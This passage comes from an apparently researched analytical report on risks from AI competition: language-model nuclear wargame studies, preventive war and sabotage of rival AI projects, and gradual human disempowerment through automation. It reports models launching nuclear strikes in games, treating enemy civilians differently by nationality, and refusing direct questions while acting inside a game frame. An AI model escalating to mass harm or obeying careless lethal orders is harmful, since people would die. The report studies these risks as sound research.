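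Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. But when the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, though the instruction added no facts about the game. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent of runs.

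The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, and Scale AI. It asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 situations written by experts. Varying the countries and wording, and running each question five times, produced 380,560 answers. In crises that could escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers. The models recommended either threatening to use them or using them in 8 to 23 percent.

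GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country against another model | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, in more desperate crises | 8 of 8 appearances |
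| Touchent | Win a board game against a country that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, so a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 20 percent of games. The rest of the difference must come from the situations, rules and instructions, since the model was the same.

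Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answered the same question differently from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference could reflect bias or the two countries' real situations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier test of foreign policy decisions in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

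Results may not carry over to newer models either. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern.

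### Comparisons with human experts

Researchers need to know what people would do in the same game to judge whether a model is unusually aggressive. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive", but in the sentence Touchent quotes from the study, "significantly" describes the effect of changing the scenario.

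Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large number of them. Payne had none either. He compares his models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but the comparison is unfair because real leaders would have to live with the consequences. League and Dawson point out that wargames encourage players to act more than they would in reality. A better control group for Payne's study would be people playing his game under his scoring rules, and some of them might use nuclear weapons too.

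### Misaligned, obedient or playing a game

A model that launches a nuclear strike in a game may be misaligned, or it may be following its instructions. In Touchent's game, the models were told to win and launching guaranteed a win, so those that launched followed their instructions more closely than those that held back. Red's behavior in League and Dawson's third version also looks like obedience to a badly chosen order.

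The model may also treat the exercise as fiction. Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a strike. These models evidently respond differently to a game than to a serious question, so a launch in the game is weak evidence of what they would recommend in a real crisis.

In games without fixed rules, the referee who decides what each move leads to may be another language model. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that this model can add escalation when it describes the results, and argues that no such game should inform military planning without an auditable case for its safety.

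None of these researchers reports a model using nuclear weapons after its government had ordered it not to, which would be much better evidence of misalignment. But for a country that relies on AI, a model that obeys a careless order could be just as deadly. That case would be harder to count as rogue AI, so whether the model disobeyed matters to anyone deciding where to list the risk.

### An experiment on the race itself

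All these games involve conflict, but a race to automate begins before the crisis, when each government decides how much to delegate. Touchent comes closest to varying competitive pressure. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its country was losing and in none when it was level or ahead. This resembles the finding that people who fall behind in a simplified AI race take more risks. But the country already had an AI adviser in every version, so the game can't show whether fear of a rival would make a government adopt one.

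CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is a better starting point. It describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organizers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. An experiment on the AI race could keep this design and also have players decide whether to delegate to AI.

Each team would command a country in a border crisis and decide beforehand whether its forces could retaliate without human approval. Half the teams would hear that the rival kept people in charge of retaliation, and half that it had automated it. The rival's forces would follow the same rules in both groups, so only the teams' beliefs would differ. In a separate set of games, the organizers would randomly choose which teams had to automate retaliation, to measure how much automation itself increases escalation.

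Suppose 30 percent of teams delegate when they think the rival hasn't automated, and 70 percent when they think it has. Suppose also that delegation raises the chance of serious escalation from 10 to 35 percent. If delegation has the same effect on teams that choose it as on teams randomly assigned to it, fear of the rival's automation would add 0.4 × 25, or 10 percentage points, to the chance of escalation. Half the games should include a false alarm, and the other half a real border incident with no faults. Only the games with a real incident could provide evidence of residual race risk, because a war that starts with a false alarm counts as an accident.

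Such an experiment would be expensive. With these numbers, the chance of escalation would be 17.5 percent in one group and 27.5 percent in the other. The organizers would need about 270 games in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. League and Dawson doubt that even a well-funded program could run enough human games to control for everything that affects a wargame. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but as Panda and Reddie argue, the results would be about language models, not the people who decide whether to rely on them.

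### Whether AI advice could steady a crisis

AI could also make war less likely by helping people understand what is happening. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help people see how a crisis might escalate, but would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Panda and Reddie are skeptical of AI players in wargames, but think language models could help human players work out how an adversary might respond.

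Payne's games give this argument some support. In one, Claude generated a warning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned attack, and it de-escalated. A frightened leader might need that kind of warning. In another game, Claude identified a dangerous spiral between the two sides but still selected a large nuclear escalation. A human leader could have accepted that assessment and decided against escalating.

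The models' forecasts were useful but unreliable. About two-thirds of Claude's predictions were within 50 points of what its opponent did, on a scale that went up to 1,000. But near deadlines, Claude and Gemini sometimes expected GPT-5.2 to hold back because it had done so earlier, just before it escalated sharply. All these predictions were about other language models, so a human adversary might be easier or harder to predict.

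Slovic and Lin (2026) write in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could make a crisis worse by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, overwhelming them with information and speeding up escalation. People may also come to approve an AI's recommendations with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues warned. A machine doesn't panic, but that may not always be an advantage. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

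The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured is a problem for a leader who asks for advice only once. A staff that asked the same question five times would at least see when the answers conflicted, and could treat the conflict as a reason to wait.

None of these studies compares leaders who have AI advice with leaders who don't, so the size of any steadying effect is unknown. That size would also depend on competition. If AI cuts the time needed to check a warning from four minutes to one, an officer gains three minutes to think, but a government that fears a faster rival may instead strike back three minutes sooner.

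## Checking a third route: war fought to stop a rival's AI

A country could go to war over AI before anyone had built the AI it feared. Suppose one government believes that a rival will soon have an AI system powerful enough to dominate it permanently. It might bomb the rival's data centers, using ordinary missiles and human commanders, and regard this as self-defense. Political scientists call this *preventive war*, a war a state starts because it expects a rival to become too strong later.

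Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI. The others are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, societal collapse after a series of disruptions, and gradual disempowerment by obedient AI systems. They argue that solving the technical problem of alignment would by itself remove only the risk of a misaligned takeover.

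### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War does so much damage that two rational governments can usually find a deal they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that a country about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, such as control of a region. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, so both would do better with an equal split, worth 50. But next year B's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. War will then be worth 80 to B and nothing to A. A deal that gives B 80 and splits the remaining 20 equally would leave A with only 10, less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now.

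B could try to prevent the war by promising to keep the equal split. Both countries would gain if B kept its word. But next year B could get 80 by fighting and only 50 by keeping the promise, so A has no reason to believe B. They fight, and each expects 40 instead of 50.

In reality A can't be sure that B's AI will work. If the chance that it works is q, A loses an average of 40q by waiting, because its share would fall from 50 to 10 if the AI worked. A gains by attacking only if 40q is more than it would lose from the war itself.

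| Cost of the war to A | A attacks if it thinks B's chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 40 or more | Never |

The thresholds double if A can attack only B's data centers and such an attack has an even chance of stopping the AI. They fall if A has more to lose. A nuclear war would never be worth fighting over a region, but a government that expects permanent subjection might put its loss at 200 instead of 40. It would then accept a war with losses of 50 if it thought B had more than a 25 percent chance of success.

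Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND use similar variables in a 2025 working paper. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists them as the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The example above doesn't include the last variable, which matters because a leader who expects to fight B eventually has little reason to wait until B is stronger.

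### The beliefs that motivate a race

The best-known argument for an American race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) depends on the same kind of shift in power. Its advocates believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that China could reason the same way. An advantage large enough to justify the race would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China and Russia would have reason to see the American project as a threat to their survival and to attack it before it was finished.

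Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without much risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. In that case it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
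- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. The race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If American security is good enough to prevent theft, China loses its main alternative to attacking. Moving the work to a few secure sites would also make it easier to bomb.

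This is a strong reply to someone who wants to race for a decisive advantage. It is weaker evidence that a war is likely, because Katzke and Futerman only assume for the sake of argument that such an advantage exists. They also cite simulation games in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked, but such games tend to encourage drastic action.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. An agreement that both could verify might provide that much confidence.

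Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The worked example suggests a possible reason. A country that is behind has to attack while its rival's AI is still unproven and the rival can hit back at full strength. A country that already has AGI knows that it works, and may have new weapons that let it attack with fewer losses.

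### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of an attack will prevent the race from getting that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the others through AI because each knows that its rivals would sabotage its project.

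*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. The motive could be fear of a rival's power or fear that the rival will lose control of its AI.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, that China would respond with sabotage, and that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The scheme is most dangerous if only the third claim is false, because China would then carry out its threat and the United States would fight.

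The threat works only if a state can see when a rival is getting too close. Large data centers are hard to hide, but their size and power use don't reveal how capable the models inside are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Even a well-informed government can make a serious mistake about a hidden program. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 citing weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found.

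The attacker also needs targets it can destroy. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A concentrated project would be more vulnerable, but a government that expects an attack has reason to disperse its computers. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, though experts disagree about whether they could stop a large program.

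Finally, both sides have to keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the option of a cyber or conventional attack could make war more likely, since the attacker may hope that its victim won't respond with nuclear weapons. A government might attack expecting the outcome in the first row of the table and get the one in the last.

Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM could also encourage a state to rush the last stage of development before its rival can act.

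Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts their scheme, and that clear threats are safer than vague ones. This answer is reasonable if governments already expect sabotage. If they don't, a public doctrine of attacking AI projects could create the fear it is supposed to manage.

### Reasons to expect no war

States have attacked rivals' weapons programs before, but usually when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. But the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. This is an important counterexample to the worry about monopolies, although the United States had few bombs then and could not have been sure of a quick victory.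 American officials also discussed attacking China's program in the early 1960s and decided against it.

AI may also give its owner less of an advantage than the bomb did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slight lead may not be enough for military dominance. A country whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can steal models or train its own on the leader's output, and the leader still has to build drones and other weapons in large numbers. If leads stay small, a rival has less reason to fear permanent defeat.

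Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no government would face a single moment when it had to choose between war and submission. He found in early 2026 that American officials expected to stay ahead, and that most reports on Chinese experts' views described a gradual contest in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model.

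Fearon thought in 2025 that a nuclear power could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But leaders may go to war if they merely believe a rival could gain a decisive advantage. In the example with a war costing 10, A attacks if it believes B has a 30 percent chance of success, even if the true chance is 3 percent.

Ignorance of what AI could do might therefore keep the peace for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack but also less likely to prepare for a loss of control. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks government advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may also give those leaders more reason to attack a rival.

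Complacency might not last if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues think governments might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban Missile Crisis. War over Taiwan is a more familiar danger. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

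### Threats and attacks in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, political talk had become more consistent with the racing argument. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Neither Trump's statement nor the Chinese position they describe amounts to a threat of attack.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, contains the most explicit discussion of attacking. It recommends an exercise in which American officials would consider how and when to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting military strikes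 and notes that no incident had occurred. Recommending an exercise is much less than proposing a war, but the difference may not reassure Chinese officials. The CNAS report also says that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for an attack.

Data centers have already been targeted in a war fought for other reasons. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). Analysts believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). An Iranian news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to examine the facility's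 role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. About a month later, another strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

Iran's attacks show that data centers are vulnerable, since losing the cooling equipment alone can take one offline. But the attacks were not a preventive war over AI, because Iran was already at war and was targeting computers it linked to current military operations, not a project that might make its enemy unbeatable later.

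### An AI risk or an old kind of war

A preventive war can pass the first three steps of the test for a separate cause more easily than a flash war. No AI has to disobey or malfunction, and the attacker may want to destroy buildings without killing many people. If the war turned nuclear, leaders would eventually order mass killing. This would not disqualify the war under the supposition that nobody intends mass harm, because that supposition is there to exclude misuse of AI, and the misuse category does not cover leaders using ordinary nuclear weapons.

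The fourth step, checking whether the war would have happened without competition, needs more care. If China and the United States would have fought over Taiwan anyway, the AI race did not cause the war. If AI raised the chance of war from 10 to 12 percent, only that 2-point increase could count as residual race risk. Some of the increase might remain without a race, because a country developing AI at its own pace could still frighten its neighbors. But slower development would give them more time to catch up or check what it was doing, so the race accounts for the danger that this extra time would have removed.

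Most attacks on data centers would also fall far short of a catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. To reach that level, a limited attack would have to escalate, most plausibly to nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues call war and being overtaken by a rival new versions of old concerns, and treat loss of control as the new danger. There is a good case for this view. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off its oil, but historians classify the result as a war rather than an oil disaster. But someone deciding on an oil embargo needs to know that it might lead to war. A government deciding whether to announce a race for superintelligence needs to know the same about its announcement, and may not look for that information in a chapter on nuclear weapons.

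Where preventive war belongs therefore depends on what the overview covers. An overview of AI risks should give it its own row, because misuse, misalignment and accidents don't include it. An overview of all global risks probably already has an entry for nuclear war, so to avoid double counting it should put the danger there and record in the competition column how much AI adds.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, shows how the overlap can arise. Mitre, a RAND vice president, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

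1. give the first country to build it a decisive "wonder weapon"
2. shift the global balance of power
3. help non-experts make dangerous weapons
4. act as an independent power in the world
5. cause instability while countries and companies race to build it

A war over AI belongs under the fifth problem, but the reason for fighting it would be fear of the first or second. This overlap is harmless in testimony, but it would distort the total if the problems' probabilities were added together.

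Another reason to list preventive war separately is that better alignment might not make it less likely. Better alignment would reduce the fear that a rival's AI will escape control, but it could increase the fear of what the rival will do with an AI that reliably follows orders.

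## Tracing the corporate route: automated jobs and decisions

AI that reliably follows orders could also be dangerous in a country at peace. Companies might use it to replace their workers and then their managers, until people could no longer change course. The usual explanation for this is competition, but even a company without rivals would have reason to replace workers with cheaper machines, so the race may account for only part of the danger.

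### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. Even a dictator needs taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does people's work better than they can would remove that need.

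In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of GDP. Companies make coffee and shoes because people have wages to spend on them. As AI takes over jobs, people earn less in wages. Companies also let AI choose their suppliers and investments, because those that wait for human approval react too late. Students and employers see little point in training for work that AI will soon do, so fewer people could take the work back. Eventually AI-run businesses do most of the buying, and the economy produces what they need.

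Governments go through a similar change. Taxes on labor supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). A government funded by AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. Replacing police officers and soldiers with obedient machines would also remove people who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

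Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to correct. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that had grown rich from automation could also lobby against limits on it.

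Competition is only one of the pressures behind all this.

| | Where competition enters | What pushes the same way without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to faster ones | AI is easy to copy, works around the clock and escapes many of the taxes and rules that apply to human labor |
| **State** | Governments fear falling behind other countries | AI makes administration cheaper and doesn't challenge its superiors |
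| **Culture** | AI-assisted work may crowd out purely human work | AI offers patience, affection and personalized entertainment |

The process could end in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but decide very little. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't reliably get food, energy or basic freedoms, even though the economy is producing more than ever.

### Ten firms and a lost customer

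*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the beginning of the economic route. In its model, identical firms sell to the same customers, and AI can do each job as well as a worker and costs less. Workers spend part of their wages on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover only part of their income. Each firm decides how many jobs to automate, and all the firms share the resulting fall in sales.

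Suppose there are ten firms, and one replaces a worker who earned $80,000 with an AI that costs $40,000, saving $40,000. The worker then finds part-time work for $20,000. If the worker spends all their income on the ten firms' products, the firms' sales fall by $60,000, or $6,000 each. The firm that automated is therefore $34,000 better off, while the ten together are $20,000 worse off.

If every firm automates one job, each saves $40,000 and loses $60,000 in sales. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine automated would do even worse, losing $54,000 in sales and saving nothing. So automating leaves a firm better off whatever the others do, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma that the firms cannot escape by recognizing it.

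The trap disappears if there is only one firm, because it would bear the whole $60,000 loss from automating and would therefore keep the worker. With two firms, one that automates still gains $10,000 after bearing $30,000 of the loss, so two are enough to create the trap. In general, a firm automates if its saving exceeds the lost demand divided by the number of firms. Competition therefore helps cause the loss in this model rather than only making it worse.

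Better AI strengthens the incentive. If the AI also produces more than the worker did, the first firm to use it takes customers from the others. Once all ten firms use it, these gains cancel out, but any firm that gave it up would lose customers to the rest. Falling wages would weaken the incentive by making workers cheaper, but they would also leave workers with less to spend.

The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes other firms, which is $54,000 in the example. A firm that automated a job would save $40,000 but lose $6,000 in sales and pay $54,000 in tax, leaving it $20,000 worse off. The firm would then bear the full loss from automating the job, which it now shares with its rivals.

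Other remedies do less in the model. A universal basic income gives people money to spend whether or not a firm automates, so the $34,000 incentive stays the same. A tax on profits takes the same percentage in either case, so automating remains more profitable. Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat, because they spend part of it. An agreement among the firms would remove the problem completely only if all of them joined, and each could gain by quietly breaking it.

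The model probably exaggerates the loss of demand. It includes the possibility that owners might spend their extra profits, though in the example they would have to spend one and a half times what they saved to make up for the lost customers. But it omits the fact that the $40,000 the firm pays for AI also becomes somebody's income, perhaps an electrician's at a data center. If the electrician and the owners each spent half of their $40,000 on the ten firms' products, demand would fall by $20,000 instead of $60,000, ignoring later rounds of spending, and the ten firms together would gain $20,000. Prices may also fall, so people could buy more even if they spent less.

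*The AI Layoff Trap* and Kulveit and colleagues also describe different dangers. Firms in the trap suffer because they need human customers, so their owners have a financial reason to support the tax. Owners would have no such reason in an economy where AI-run businesses mostly sell to one another, as in the production web. The trap might therefore be easier to escape early, while companies still depend on spending by the people they lay off.

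### Rivalry or a lower price

A company without rivals would still automate some jobs. Suppose laid-off workers find better jobs than in the first example, so each automated job removes only $20,000 of demand. Suppose also that some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the cost of switching rises by $1,000 with each percentage point of jobs automated. Each of the ten firms bears $2,000 of the lost demand, so it keeps automating until the switching cost reaches $38,000, at 38 percent of jobs. A single firm bears the full $20,000 and stops at 20 percent, so competition accounts for 18 of the 38 percentage points.

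The same distinction applies to managers. Suppose a manager who costs $150,000 a year reviews an AI's decisions and catches mistakes that would each have cost the company $10,000. Without rivals, the review pays for itself if the manager catches more than 15 mistakes a year. If waiting for the review also loses the company $100,000 a year in sales to faster competitors, the manager has to catch more than 25. A manager who catches 20 mistakes a year would therefore lose the job because of rivalry, while one who catches only ten would lose it even without rivals.

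Competition may only make the manager leave sooner if AI keeps improving, but it makes a permanent difference if AI stops improving at 20 mistakes. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research by Bastani and Cachon showing that effective human oversight becomes harder as AI gets better. Someone who finds one error in ten thousand decisions will struggle to keep paying attention, whether or not the company has rivals.

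Neither calculation includes everything a manager does. A manager might refuse to cut off a hospital's electricity over an unpaid bill, even if doing so would be profitable. A monopoly could lose this safeguard as easily as a company with competitors could.

### What companies had done by late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about a quarter of US businesses used AI by December 2026, as did more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Neither figure shows how much work the companies had handed over to AI, because a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a department.

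Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent. In the first 11 months of the year, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

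Total announced job cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period, and hiring plans rose by 36 percent. More than half of the fall in cuts came from government, which had announced an unusually large number in 2025. The totals are therefore weak evidence about whether AI was helping or hurting employment elsewhere in the economy.

Monthly figures also vary widely. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted only about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October, according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026). In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in blaming AI for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). One of the consumer goods makers, Procter & Gamble, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

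An employer's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, since "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "our sales are falling". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) concluded in October that labor data did not support employers' explanations. Layoff counts can also miss effects of AI because they leave out people whom companies never hired. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) puts the gap at about 19 percent by August 2026. The venture capital firm a16z responded to the 16 percent figure by saying that the same researchers had found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists workers.

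None of these figures separates automation forced by rivals from automation that saves money anyway, but the timing of layoffs is a clue. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one in 11 workers, although it finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If competition were forcing companies to automate at once, they could not wait for a recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also mentions skeptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Both points suggest that competitive pressure to cut jobs was still fairly weak.

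A better test would compare similar jobs under different amounts of competition. Researchers could follow customer-support staff at online retailers, which have many rivals, and at local water companies, which have none. If both groups lost jobs to AI equally quickly, competition would probably not be the main reason. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, because cheaper production would normally raise profits. It describes the trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

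There is less evidence about decisions than about jobs. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The layoff counts and the adoption survey measure neither. A company that kept all its staff but let AI choose its investments may be closer to disempowerment than one that laid off thousands while its directors stayed firmly in charge, even though the second would look worse in the statistics.

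### Whether new jobs would break the trap

Past technologies destroyed many jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment, because people eventually moved to other work. The ten-firm example shows how much finding other work matters. The table is again based on a worker who earned $80,000 and spends all income on the ten firms' products.

| Share of the old wage the worker recovers | Change in the ten firms' sales | Gain to the firm that automates | Gain to all ten together |
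|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$80,000 | $32,000 | −$40,000 |
| 25% | −$60,000 | $34,000 | −$20,000 |
| 50% | −$40,000 | $36,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 125% | +$20,000 | $42,000 | $60,000 |

With these numbers, the firms lose as a group only if the worker recovers less than half the old wage. If the new job pays more than the old one, competition may instead lead firms to automate too little, because each firm receives only a tenth of the extra spending it creates.

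Recent evidence is consistent with a fairly high rate of recovery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job. That delay costs them about a tenth of a year's pay, far less than the loss at which the ten firms start to suffer. Lower pay in the next job could matter more, and *The AI Layoff Trap* points out that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses in the past. Goldman Sachs estimates that building data centers has created 319,000 construction jobs, but many of these may last only until the buildings are finished.

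History is less reassuring if AI eventually does nearly everything better than people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. With AI that capable, the new jobs might go to AI as well. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by Fortune, says that if developers achieve artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". This disagreement concerns AI that companies do not yet have, so evidence from the 2026 labor market can't settle it.

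### Owners, voters and advice from AI

Without jobs, people could still own companies and elect governments. Retired people already live without wages, and politicians pay attention to them because they vote. Norway has earned large sums from oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. A country might likewise secure people's incomes and rights before it automates most of its work.

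Legal control can nevertheless give its holders less power over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who owned much of the country when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats are a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment, though, since many of their families stayed rich for generations. Shareholders may also approve whatever an AI recommends because they can't judge its recommendations. Voters could keep the right to choose a government while AI systems drafted its laws and ran its departments.

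Warnings from aligned AI might prevent a production web, but they would not free the ten firms, since every firm in the model already understands the trap. The warnings could be much more useful to voters, who can demand the tax. AI might also help firms verify one another's payrolls, which would make an agreement easier to enforce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with an automated economy. Delegates could slow people's loss of influence, but anyone who left every negotiation to them would still depend on AI.

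*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to riots or to a government that halts data center construction. Lost sales could also leave companies with less money to invest in AI. Either would give people more time to respond. But governments that saw AI as essential to national security might keep paying for it through a severe recession.

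### When hardship becomes a catastrophe

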